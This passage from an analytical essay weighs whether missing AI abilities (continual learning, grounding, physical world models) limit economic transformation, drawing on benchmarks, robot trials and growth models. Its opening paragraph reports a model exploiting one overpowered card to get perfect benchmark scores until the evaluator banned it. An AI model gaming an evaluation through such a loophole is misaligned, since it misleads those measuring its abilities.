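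In September, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, Epoch AI reported in October. Earlier models had used the card without exploiting it, though the best human player had exploited it too. Epoch AI then banned the card because it wanted to measure broad learning, not the discovery of a single trick. The ban hardly affected the other models Epoch AI checked, but it makes the comparison with people slightly unfair to AI, because the human players had been allowed to use the card. Even so, Epoch AI says that since Astra's release, frontier models have averaged above the median human and have occasionally matched the best one.

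A model may score well because it was good from the start, so Epoch AI measures learning by comparing a model's result after ten plays with its result in a separate run of only two. At the time of the audit, the difference was zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained 5 of the 21 objectives in one experimental setting, and other leading models had gained 2 to 3. In a later analysis, *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten plays. People can't do a separate run because they remember the first one, so Epoch AI compares their last two plays with their first two. This may somewhat inflate the human figure, since people knew the first two plays wouldn't count.

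The models' weights never changed in these tests. The gain came from stronger models, which took better notes and used them better with very simple scaffolding. A critic who said in July that LLMs couldn't get better with practice was describing the models available then. There are still signs of a limit. Ten plays are about 20 to 40 hours of human play, and when Epoch AI gave models 18 plays, they did little better than with ten. Epoch had stopped running the longer version by late September, so the newest models may not have been tested on it.

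### Changing the weights after release

Notes may never hold everything that Patel's editors know, so some researchers want the weights themselves to keep changing. The best-known proposals come from Google. Its Titans design, from the end of 2024, adds a small memory network to the main model and works as follows:

1. The model takes in a long text in segments.
2. The memory network tries to recall what goes with each new item. The worse it does, the more surprising the item.
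3. A small training step changes the memory network's weights, with larger changes for more surprising items. Older memories gradually fade.
4. Before the next segment, the model queries the memory network and adds the results to its context.

The main weights stay frozen. Developers train the whole system in advance so that the memory network becomes good at selecting what to store. The largest version had 760 million weights.

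In Nested Learning, published in November 2025, the same researchers note that an ordinary transformer learns at only two speeds. It adapts to its context with every token, while its weights don't change at all. They built a model called Hope with layers that update at speeds in between, so that the faster layers can absorb new information while the slower ones preserve older knowledge. In one experiment, they added such layers to a Llama model with 8 billion weights and had it learn to translate two rare languages, Manchu and then Kalamang. With ordinary in-context learning, the model lost most of its ability in Manchu after learning Kalamang. With three levels of memory, it kept nearly all of that ability.

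This is direct evidence that a change in design can reduce catastrophic forgetting, but only on a small scale. The largest Hope model trained from scratch had 1.3 billion weights, while Transformer cites an estimate of a trillion for Gemini 3 Pro. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer the method was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". He thinks a human-level learner would also have to collect its own training data from new experiences and work out for itself what problem it faces. Ali Behrouz, the lead author of Nested Learning, said he doubted his results were enough.

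In February 2026 the company Sakana AI presented a newer method, a network that immediately turns a document into a LoRA add-on containing its content, with no separate training run. Other researchers let a model train itself briefly on the text in front of it. Asawa and colleagues point out that developers usually test such methods on how well the model predicts text, absorbs facts or does a new task with a ready-made training set. These tests don't measure whether a system gets better at a job as it works.

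Cost is another obstacle. A company can serve many customers cheaply in one batch because they all use the same weights, and it loses this saving if each customer's weights differ. Only the memory network would differ between customers with Titans, whereas nearly all the weights could differ with Hope. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* therefore expects the first uses to be updates that many users share, or a model that one firm pays to keep training on its own code and documents. A firm that pays a senior engineer more than $200,000 a year might find that worthwhile. Safety concerns could hold the technique back even where it works and is worth the money. In January 2026 the computer scientist Yejin Choi warned that if models keep learning after release, the safety tests they passed beforehand may no longer be valid.

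## Grounding

Grounding concerns what a system's words stand for, whereas world models, causal reasoning and continual learning are abilities to do something. People who use the word "chair" have seen chairs and sat on them. Emily Bender and others argue that a system trained only on text can connect the word only to other words. Critics often go on to conclude that the system will fail at tasks, but that claim needs separate evidence.

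### The Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry explains one unknown symbol with other unknown symbols, so the learner keeps looking up symbols without finding out what any of them mean. Harnad thought this would be very hard for someone learning Chinese as a second language. Scholars have managed something like it with ancient scripts, but they could draw on their first language and their knowledge of the world. He thought it would be impossible for someone learning Chinese as a first language.

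He had in mind the symbolic AI of the time, programs that apply explicit rules to symbols according to their shape alone. The symbols mean something to the people who use the program, as the words in a book do to its readers. Harnad called such meaning "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". His own proposal was to start from the senses:

1. The system stores copies of what objects project onto its senses, which lets it judge how alike two horses look.
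2. It learns which features reliably separate horses from donkeys, mules and anything else it might confuse with them.
3. It attaches the name "horse" to whatever has those features.
4. It combines names into descriptions, so that a system that can recognize horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a definition.

Because of the fourth step, only some words need a direct link to the senses. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) examines how many words a person must already know to learn all the others from a dictionary. Harnad returned to this question in *Language Writ Large* (2024), which includes a dialogue with GPT-4, and argued that people need much more sensory learning than that formal minimum. For example, an animal, a child too young to talk or a castaway alone on an island can learn to tell edible mushrooms from inedible ones only by trial and error, while someone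 with other people around can also ask them. Thousands of people have in effect told an LLM about mushrooms, but it has never learned about them by trial and error.

### The Chinese room and the octopus

Harnad built on a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagined himself in a room, following rules for answering Chinese messages with Chinese symbols that he doesn't understand. His answers are so good that Chinese speakers can't tell them from a native's, even after a lifetime of testing. He concluded that a computer following the same rules wouldn't understand Chinese either.

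Searle's argument assumes from the start that the Chinese room performs flawlessly. Whether or not he was right about understanding, a company could put the room in charge of its Chinese customer service and lose nothing. A text-trained system could quite possibly mean nothing by its words and still do the work, and only failure at the work would matter to the economy. Firms already rely on accounting software that works without understanding what an invoice is, because the people who enter the figures and read the results supply the meaning.

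Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller made both claims in a 2020 paper. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what speakers want to achieve with their words. They argue that a system that has only seen the expressions can't learn the relation. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one islander.

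The octopus handles small talk well. When the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has built, it can reply that this is a great idea. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon from the few sticks she has. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it can't work out an answer. Bender and Koller also gave the islander's plea to GPT-2, an LLM from 2019, and its replies were useless.

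Today's chatbots give sensible advice when someone sends them such a plea. A defender of the octopus argument can reply that people have written a great deal about bears and spears, and that the octopus would also have coped if it had overheard enough about them. That is true, but it means that the octopus failed because it had the wrong training data, and an islander who had never heard of bears might not have done much better. To show that lack of meaning causes failure, Bender and Koller would need problems that nobody has written about and that ungrounded systems can't solve. GPT-6 Astra has already solved some problems of that kind, including ARC-AGI-3's games without instructions and the causal puzzles in which every variable had a random name. It is still plausible that systems will fail when a task depends on information that isn't in their training data or inputs, but that is a narrower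 claim, and it applies to people too.

### Reference without senses

Some philosophers also reject the claim about meaning. Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that LLMs compute with vectors (lists of numbers) rather than the symbols Harnad had in mind, but that a similar problem arises for them. They distinguish five things people call grounding and argue that the one that matters is referential grounding, the link between an internal state and the thing in the world it is about. Sensorimotor grounding, the link to perception and movement, is another of the five.

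On Mollo and Millière's account, reference comes from history. A smoke alarm's beep is about smoke because engineers chose a mechanism that responds to smoke. An LLM learned from text by people who were in contact with the world, so a causal chain connects Paris to the model's states. Human feedback strengthens the link, because when raters reward an answer about Paris for being true, not just for sounding like something a person would write, training favors internal states that track facts about Paris. They think some models achieve reference in limited domains even without such feedback. They also argue that having senses or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

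Some writers on grounding decline to say whether LLMs understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks why referential grounding matters if it isn't evidence of understanding. An employer might also ask why it matters, because a model whose word "bolt" refers to real bolts may still be unable to tighten one.

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, concludes that "pure thinkers", beings that think but have no senses, are possible. Their concepts would get their content from their role in inferences, and he holds that thoughts with such content could be true or false of the world. If he is right, the absence of senses doesn't prove that an LLM can't think. Someone could still deny that an LLM understands for other reasons, such as that it isn't conscious or isn't alive, and Chalmers notes that people have argued both.

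The premise that AI systems learn only from text is also out of date. The leading models take in images and sound, and they operate computers. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes OpenAI's demonstrations of GPT-6 Astra formatting legal documents, navigating the Texas motor vehicle department's website and building a 3D model of a car's transmission. An OpenAI employee then gave it paintbrushes and a cheap robot arm, and by the fifth iteration it had painted a very good Golden Gate Bridge from a photograph. Networks that learn to recognize objects in images roughly carry out Harnad's second and third steps, and he suggested using neural networks for this. Although current systems don't learn about mushrooms by eating them, they therefore have at least some grounding by his standard.

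### The four-year-old's eyes

Yann LeCun bases his version of the argument on the quantity of data. The Next Web reports his claim that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through vision alone as all the text on the internet, roughly 10^14 bytes. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes his calculation, which assumes that the child has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the optic nerve carries about one megabyte per second. LeCun concludes that "just training on text" will never lead to human-level intelligence.

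The arithmetic is roughly right. Sixteen thousand hours is 57.6 million seconds, so the total is 5.8 × 10^13 bytes, a little over half of 10^14. His figure of 400,000 years for reading the internet's text is also correct for someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day.

The rate for the optic nerve is much less certain. Estimates run from about 1 to 10 megabits per second, which gives the child between 7 × 10^12 and 7 × 10^13 bytes. In an earlier version of the calculation, recorded in Le's notes, *Model Distillation* (2025), LeCun assumed ten bytes per second for each of two million nerve fibers. That is 20 megabytes per second, or more than 10^15 bytes in four years. He also put the text at only about 10^13 bytes, and concluded that the child had seen 50 times more data than the biggest LLMs. The ratio has since fallen from 50 to about 1, mostly because the assumptions changed.

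Bytes are also a poor measure of what someone can learn. A child who looks at a white wall for an hour receives 3.6 billion bytes at LeCun's rate and learns almost nothing from them. LeCun accepts that video is highly redundant but says that a system such as his JEPA needs redundancy to learn. That is a fair point about training such a system, but it makes a raw byte count even less informative about how much there is to learn.

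Counting words instead of bytes gives quite a different result. A young child hears something like 10 million words a year. GPT-3 trained on about 500 billion, over 10,000 times what a child hears in four years, and still learned less efficiently. Children who are blind from birth receive almost none of LeCun's 10^14 bytes and grow up with normal intelligence, so a large amount of visual data can't be necessary for human-level thought. But they do touch things, move around and get a response to what they do, which suggests that LLMs trained on text have missed interaction more than data.

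AI companies could easily make up a shortage of bytes with video, since 10^14 bytes is about 28,000 hours of it at one megabyte per second. LeCun's conclusion is about training on text alone, so it doesn't apply to a model that also learns from images, video or its own actions. His argument is most convincing for knowledge that robots need but people rarely write down, such as how hard to squeeze a wet glass.

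### How well robots work

Robots provide a direct test of the practical claim that AI can't handle the physical world. In February 2026 Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for Epoch AI, rated autonomous robots on 14 tasks. Two tasks, warehouse picking and underwater inspection, had reached full commercial use. Two more, carrying people around buildings and delivering food, were in pilots. The other ten were still in the laboratory. Success depended heavily on how controlled the setting was:

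| Task | Setting | Success rate | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking mixed items | Warehouses | Over 99% | Close to human |
| Folding towels and napkins | Commercial laundries | About 99% | About 60% of human speed |
| Sorting packages | One-hour demonstration | About 95% | A quarter of human speed |
| Folding jeans | Demonstration | 75% | At most a tenth of human speed |
| Precise tasks such as using a key | Demonstration | About 52% on average | About a fifth of human speed, for the key |

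Rivière and Denain thought the main obstacle was transfer to new objects and places, which few demonstrations tested. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026), a benchmark for models that turn images and instructions into robot movements, makes a related point. A robot that can handle new lighting or new objects on the table separately may still fail when both change at once, so high scores on familiar tasks don't show that it will work elsewhere.

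The best test of transfer so far came in September 2026. Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its robots tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels there. 凤凰网's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026) reports 237 successes in 420 trials, or 56%. According to 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the tidying task. Partial success counted as failure, as did any safety intervention by a person. Figure had trained the robots on these three chores elsewhere, so only the homes and objects were new.

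In a controlled comparison, Figure also tested a model with the same design and the same training on the chores, but without earlier training on its large dataset of human behavior. That model succeeded only 9% of the time, Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. So transfer improved greatly with more data of the right kind. Figure says that it now collects about 35 minutes of human experience every second, which would add up to LeCun's 16,000 waking hours in less than eight hours. However, Figure ran the test on its own product, and a 56% success rate is far from reliable. If the robot succeeds at each chore independently at that rate, it would finish all three in a row less than one time in five.

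LLMs have also begun to control robots directly, and they improved very quickly in the autumn. In September, GPT-6 Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20, according to 虎嗅网's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). Astra chose where the gripper should go, and conventional software computed the joint movements. When Astra tried to steer a four-legged robot directly, at 50 commands a second, it was too slow, and the robot walked for only five seconds. Le Fil Robotique's *Exploration systématique des capacités de GPT-6 Astra comme politiques incarnées* (2026) reports that Astra reached 48% on part of the RoboDojo benchmark when it shared control with a specialized robot model.

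In November, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested newer models on a simulated humanoid. Each model practiced each of ten tasks five times, kept only its own notes and code, and then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra never failed at playing a toy piano, using an abacus or fitting a part on a conveyor. But across 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models together got only five dishes into the rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

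Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks LLMs first and second at robot control, ahead of every model designed specifically for it. This counts against the view that LLMs are a dead end for physical work. On RoboDojo's real robots, however, the top LLM fully finishes only one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each success takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. Playground calculates that a year of progress at the pace since September would raise the success rate to nine in ten, with each success taking about three minutes and $12. At the pace of the past two years, the success rate would reach only about a quarter. The slower figure is safer to plan around, because the faster one rests on only three months of progress and Playground sells robot evaluations. The new LLMs do better with robots than their coding scores would predict, which Playground attributes to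 AI companies training them specifically for robot use. If so, ordinary further training is already supplying part of the missing ability.

Factories are easier for robots than homes because the owner can arrange them around the robot. During a ten-month pilot at BMW's plant in South Carolina, a Figure robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts into position for welding, Salvador reports. That works out to about 72 parts an hour. BMW had to add safety barriers and improve the plant's 5G coverage. In homes, companies still rely on people. 1X sells its NEO robot for $20,000 with only basic autonomy, and buyers can schedule a remote human to supervise difficult chores.

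Robots' ability to work in unfamiliar places is weak and unreliable but improving fast. Some physical work hardly requires this ability. Five million industrial robots were operating in 2025, and most follow fixed routines. An arm that welds the same joint on every car does valuable work without understanding what a car is.

### Work that needs no body

Much other work involves no physical handling. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of all wages. Their estimate is the best-known proxy for the share of pay that goes to work that needs no body, but it is inexact. They counted most teaching as possible from home, though many parents of young children found that it worked poorly during the pandemic. On the other hand, many jobs that require someone's presence include hours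 of desk work, such as a doctor's notes or a site manager's schedules. The share of jobs that people can do from home is considerably lower in poorer countries.

Gamble claimed, in support of LeCun's company, that most of the economy runs on physical systems. Measured by American wages, that is therefore only barely true. Nearly half of pay goes to jobs that an AI could in principle do through a screen. That is several times what the revenue threshold requires, so an AI that did no physical work could still pass it. Full automation does require capable robots. Whether the growth threshold requires them depends on how much the remaining physical work would slow down everything else.

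## Whether large economic effects require the missing ability

In November 2026 no LLM could reliably load a dishwasher, but AI could change most of the economy while people went on loading dishwashers. Anyone who holds the necessity premise has to deny this, because on that premise large effects must wait for the missing ability, X. Critics usually defend it by describing how people work, as Patel did with his editors. That is only the first of three claims they need:

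- *Human reliance:* people use X to do the job.
- *Technical necessity:* any system that does the job must have X.
- *Economic necessity:* the economy can't change much until AI does the job.

Each of these can be true while the next is false.

### How people work and what the work requires

Elevator operators judged by eye when to stop so that the car lined up with the floor, and they learned where their regular passengers wanted to go. Automatic elevators need neither skill, because sensors line up the car and passengers press a button to choose their floor. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, list elevator operators with typists and travel agents as workers whose tasks software and simple robots have mostly taken over.

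Travel agents are a closer parallel to the dispute over continual learning. A good agent remembers that a client hates early flights, but a booking website doesn't need to, because it shows the client every flight and lets them choose. Choosing still requires knowing the client's tastes, which the client already does.

In some cases an ability is technically necessary. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent must have a transition model if it does well at a wide range of goals that take many steps. A system that only has to do one job in one place needs far less.

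Even if a job can't be done without the missing ability, the rest of the economy could still change. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people will probably do for at least several decades, including running a kindergarten classroom, playing professional sports and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. If AI did everything else, few people would say the economy hadn't changed. The best argument against this view is that tasks depend on one another, so a few that AI can't do may hold back all the others.

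### When one mistake spoils the product

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components, exploded because cold weather made its O-ring seals malfunction. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built a model of production around such cases. Leaving out machinery, it is

expected value = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ × (value of a perfect product),

where each q is the share of the product's value that survives one worker's handling of one task. If ten workers each have a q of 0.95, the product keeps only 60% of its value on average. Extra workers can't make up for bad ones. In Kremer's example, two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one.

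Suppose AI does nine of the ten tasks perfectly but, because it lacks X, has a q of 0.2 on the tenth. A firm that gives AI all ten tasks keeps 20% of the value and would have done better with its old staff. This is a strong argument that X is necessary, since the firm loses most of the value because of one gap. But if the firm leaves the tenth task to a person whose q is 0.95, it keeps 95% of the value. The firm can't replace the whole team, but it still gains a great deal from AI.

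Patel argues that impressive models have earned so little because the very best people produce a disproportionate share of the value in office work. In his view, people who compare AI with the median worker therefore overestimate its value. He adds that the economic effect could be explosive once models match the top performers.

Gans and Goldfarb add in *O-Ring Automation* that a worker who hands some tasks to a machine has more time for the remaining ones and does them better. Automating one task therefore changes how much a firm gains by automating another, so automating several together may be profitable even if automating any one alone would not be.

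### Redesigning jobs around a gap

The order of the work matters too. Kremer describes a studio in which one assistant prepared the canvas, another painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands if the result was good enough. A late mistake destroys more value than an early one, so the most reliable worker should come last. Many people already use AI this way when they have it write a draft that they finish themselves.

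Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a series of steps, in which AI can carry out several neighboring steps as one chain. Firms can then benefit from giving AI a step that a person would do better, because taking that step out would break the chain and add two handovers. Small improvements in AI quality may have little effect until one joins two chains, which may have a large effect. According to Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, firms may change how they group tasks into jobs even if AI automates nothing and only reduces the context lost when work is divided.

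Each of the four alleged deficits has workarounds of this kind, such as fencing off a robot's station, running a price trial, writing down why an editor cut a passage, or photographing a faulty part for a system that will never touch one.

Redesigning jobs to avoid the missing ability costs money, and it sometimes moves work to the customer without removing it, as booking websites do. It also fails where the customer is paying for the human element, as in professional sports. Some tasks are also hard to separate, so if a worker needs the missing ability for a few seconds in every minute, handing the rest to AI may take more effort than doing it.

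### Weak links across the economy

Economists have extended the idea from single products to whole economies. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones describe an economy that combines many tasks, none of which can fully replace another. As machines make some tasks cheap, spending shifts toward the others. This is Baumol's cost disease, and it makes growth depend on the economy's weak links, the tasks that are "essential and yet hard to improve".

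The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At σ = 0, more of one task doesn't help at all. At σ = 1 or more, unlimited output of any one task would be enough for unlimited output overall. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. Estimates of how easily firms substitute machines for workers mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti argue that these are upper limits for σ.

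The history of computers supports a value of σ below 1. Chips now carry about 50 million times more transistors than in the 1970s, but computers' share of income in American private business fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Software makes up about 2% of American output, and Jones and Tonetti calculate that even infinite productivity in all the tasks it does now would raise American output by only about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3.

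### The model in numbers

In a simple version, an economy has 100 workers and 100 equally important tasks, with one worker on each. Machines take over a share s of the tasks and do as much of each as anyone wants, at no cost. The 100 workers then spread out evenly over the remaining tasks, so each gets 1/(1 − s) workers. That is 2 workers if machines have taken over half the tasks and 10 if they have taken over nine tenths.

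If the tasks are perfect complements (σ = 0), each unit of output needs one unit of every task, so total output equals the quantity of the scarcest task. It rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s), which is 2 in the first case and 10 in the second.

If σ is one half, total output is the harmonic mean of the task outputs. To find it, take 1 divided by the output of each task, average the results, and divide 1 by that average. A task with unlimited output contributes zero. When machines have taken half the tasks, the other half contribute 1/2 each, the average over all tasks is 1/4, and output is 4. When machines have taken nine tenths, the remaining tenth contribute 1/10 each, the average is 1/100, and output is 100. The formula is 1/(1 − s)². For any σ below 1, output rises by

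(1/(1 − s))^(1/(1 − σ)).

Workers may be unable to move, because they lack the skills or live in the wrong place. The exponent is then σ/(1 − σ), as in Jones and Tonetti's calculations, and the gains are much smaller:

| Share machines take over | Workers | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Move freely | 2 | 2.7 | 4 |
| Half | Can't move | 1 | 1.3 | 2 |
| Nine tenths | Move freely | 10 | 27 | 100 |
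| Nine tenths | Can't move | 1 | 2.7 | 10 |

If tasks are perfect complements and workers can't move between them, automating 90% of tasks adds nothing to output and leaves 90 people without work. Even a small shortage of workers can hurt productivity. *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) finds in its model that productivity is particularly sensitive to tasks that few workers can do.

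The model also assumes that people want ever more output. Suppose that σ is 0, machines take 90 of the 100 tasks, and buyers want only twice as much output as before. Each of the ten remaining tasks then needs two workers, so 80 of the 100 workers have nothing to do.

Several other assumptions make the gains look larger than they would be. AI needs chips and electricity, so its output isn't free or unlimited. The displaced workers may be worse at their new tasks than the people already doing them. The model also leaves out buildings and machinery. In Jones and Tonetti's example, infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of output, would raise output by only 18% if σ is 0.3 and everything else stays where it is. The gain would be about 48% if the displaced workers moved into physical jobs and did them as well as the people already there, with the same buildings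 and machines as before.

The model's assumption that the list of tasks is fixed works in the opposite direction, because AI may let firms perform an old task by a new procedure that avoids the weak link.

### How much work has to need X

Let n be the share of tasks that need X and that nobody can redesign to avoid it. If AI eventually takes over all other tasks, the model caps output at 1/n times its starting level when tasks are perfect complements (σ = 0), and at 1/n² times when σ = 0.5. If n is a tenth, output could therefore still rise tenfold or more. The lack of X would keep output from doubling only if X were indispensable in more than half of all tasks at σ = 0, or in more than 71% at σ = 0.5.

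These figures depend on workers being able to move. If they can't, and σ is 0.3, a missing ability that prevents the automation of just 20% of tasks is enough to prevent a doubling. A critic can therefore defend economic necessity without showing that every task needs X, but then has to show that workers would not move throughout the forecast period.

The revenue threshold is the easiest to reach without X, because AI companies need only sell work that firms already pay for. In his interview with Amodei, Patel put the world's wage bill at more than $50 trillion a year. Revenue of $3 trillion is 6% of $50 trillion. But if competition pushed the price of AI work down to a tenth of the wages it replaces, AI would have to do work now worth $30 trillion, or 60% of all wages, to earn $3 trillion. If lacking X kept AI from doing half of all work, its revenue could then stay below the threshold,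 though the effect on jobs would be enormous.

Reaching the growth threshold depends as much on how fast automation proceeds as on how far it can go. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They got these shares by querying ChatGPT's research tool, a measurement they call "heroic". By these figures, machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. In the model with free movement and σ at 0.3, growth of 30% a year requires machines to take over about 17% a year, ten times as fast. If X protected a quarter of the tasks that people do now, growth could continue at 30% a year for about seven and a half years, and output would rise sevenfold before the protected tasks stopped it. A critic who expects no transformation within ten years therefore has to argue that automation will be slow as well as incomplete.

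Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces much of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links. But people can agree on the weak-links formula and still disagree about speed. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), for example, objects that Jones's scenarios have automation happening too late. Jones and Tonetti's historical work gives some support to those who think a missing ability would limit growth. They calculate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, the private sector would have lost 87% of its growth in productivity (output beyond what extra labor and capital explain). Improving the machines at tasks already automated contributed little, so a missing ability that kept AI out of new tasks would matter a lot.

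Full automation is different because one task that needs X is enough to prevent it, unless someone can redesign that task. The necessity premise is therefore nearly true by definition in this case, and we learn the least about the economy from it.

### The four deficits compared

A weak *world model* of physical space matters most for growth, since more than half of American pay goes to jobs that people can't do from home. If AI did all cognitive work and no physical work, the 48% gain calculated above would add 4% a year for a decade. With σ at 0.5, output would double over the decade, which is 7% a year. Either rate would be extraordinary by historical standards, but both fall short of the growth threshold. AI's poor grasp of the physical world is therefore a good argument that it won't reach that threshold, at least until robots improve.

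For *causal reasoning*, the share of work protected from automation is probably small, since published answers and trials cover so many cases. The remaining work may still be a bottleneck if few people can do it. For example, a factory that has stopped for two reasons at once produces nothing until someone finds both.

*Continual learning* is harder to assess because it is spread through almost every job. If a tenth of each job depends on what the worker has learned there, and firms can separate that tenth, one person could handle it for ten jobs. If they can't separate it, AI can't take over any of the jobs completely. Patel's claim that workers do a hundred small tasks a day that call for judgment and local knowledge implies that firms can't separate it. The travel agents show that firms sometimes can, and the codebases that Amodei described show that written records can replace some of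 what workers remember. The premise that continual learning is necessary depends on how common such cases are across occupations, which nobody has measured.

Almost no tasks require *grounding* in Bender's sense, which concerns meaning. A lack of grounding in the practical sense of handling objects would block the same physical work as a weak world model, so a critic shouldn't count the two as separate obstacles.

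### Slow firms or missing abilities

Few firms have used AI to transform their work, which seems odd if they already could. Patel thinks the usual explanation, that new technology spreads slowly, is "cope", a comforting story that hides what the models can't do. He argues that an AI able to do the work would be easier to bring in than a person. Firms hire people constantly, although it is hard to tell good candidates from bad ones and mistakes are expensive. An AI worker could read a company's messages and files in minutes, and a firm that had vetted one copy could start any number of others.

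Amodei answered him in their February 2026 interview that adoption is fast but not infinitely fast. His example was Claude Code, which a developer at a large company can set up as easily as one at a startup, but which individual developers and startups adopt many months before a large food distributor does. At the large company, lawyers and security staff have to approve it, executives have to justify spending perhaps $50 million, and managers have to plan how 3,000 developers will start using it. This is good evidence for delay, because the product and the task are the same in both places. Amodei also said that trillions in revenue might follow one or two years after AI reached the level of a "country of geniuses", and that he could stretch this to five years, though he doubted it would take that long.

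Patel and Amodei disagreed less than the slogans suggest. Patel accepted that diffusion would cause a slight slowdown, and Amodei denied that current systems were basically AGI.

Surveys of firms lend some support to Amodei. Using official British data running to 2025, Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *More than Just Plug & Play* that 24.3% of the smallest firms used AI, compared with 44.4% of those with 250 or more employees. In the accompanying working paper, *More than just Plug and Play* (2026), they found that better-managed firms were more likely to adopt AI, especially firms good at measuring performance. The same management practices had no relationship with the adoption of robots or specialized software. This is only a correlation, and well-managed firms may have more work that suits AI. But if capability were the only constraint, it would be surprising for management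 to matter this much.

Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, reports similar problems from executives. Employees say they get more done, but their companies see little result. AI has sped up writing code but not deciding what to do with it, so those decisions are a weak link within the firm. Some banks are holding back on AI agents because they might be liable if an agent bought something a customer didn't want. Patel's comparison with hiring leaves out this liability problem, since a bank already has rules and insurance for a clerk's mistakes.

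Patel could reply that the missing ability itself causes these delays. A new employee adapts to the firm, while the firm has to adapt to current AI by rewriting procedures, adding checks and recording things that everyone used to remember. That seems right, so missing abilities and slow adoption aren't competing explanations. An AI with a gap may need a redesigned workplace, and redesign takes time. When factories adopted electricity, owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor, and the big gains came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building. The redesign produced those gains even though the motors couldn't adapt to the factory themselves. So Patel's comparison is good evidence that today's AI is not a drop-in replacement for a worker, but much weaker evidence that it can't transform the economy in some other way.

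Researchers could measure how much delay and missing ability each limit AI's economic effects by following firms that use the same model for the same task. If use and results keep improving for years with no new model, delay was holding the firms back, but if they improve only when a better model arrives, the limit was the model's ability. New companies provide another test, because they have no old procedures to rewrite. If AI can already do most of an insurer's office work and only habit keeps insurers from using it, insurers built around AI should be taking customers from the old ones wherever regulators let them compete.

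## What AI has already done while said to lack these abilities

Completed tasks test the claim that an ability is necessary more directly than market share does. If a critic says that AI systems lack X and that a certain task needs X, and a system then does the task, either the system has X or the task doesn't need it. The success alone doesn't show which.

When an AI system succeeds at a task that was said to need an ability it lacks, how much to doubt each claim depends on how sure you were of it before. Someone who was 90% sure that the system lacked the ability and 60% sure that the task needed it, and who saw no connection between the two claims, gave a 54% chance to both being true. The success rules that out. If the success was equally likely in every other case, they should now be 78% sure that the system lacks the ability and 13% sure that the task needs it, so their confidence falls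 more in the claim they were less sure of.

A critic can still reply that the task was easier than the one they had in mind, or that a person supplied X, so it matters what people contributed. Failures also need careful interpretation, since an AI may fail at a job for reasons unrelated to X.

### Two large rewrites

Programmers have long regarded rewriting a big working program as a mistake. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) recalls a famous essay from 2000 that called it the worst strategic error a software company can make. In 2026 AI agents rewrote Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs with over 22 million downloads a month, and the Copilot runtime, the scaffolding behind GitHub's coding agent. One engineer was in charge of each rewrite.

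| | Bun | Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Old code | 535,496 lines of Zig | TypeScript |
| New code | About 780,000 lines of Rust | Over 800,000 lines of Rust |
| Time | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| AI bill | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Estimate without AI | Three engineers for a year | A whole team for a year or two |
| Method | All at once | 128 batches of changes, while releases continued |

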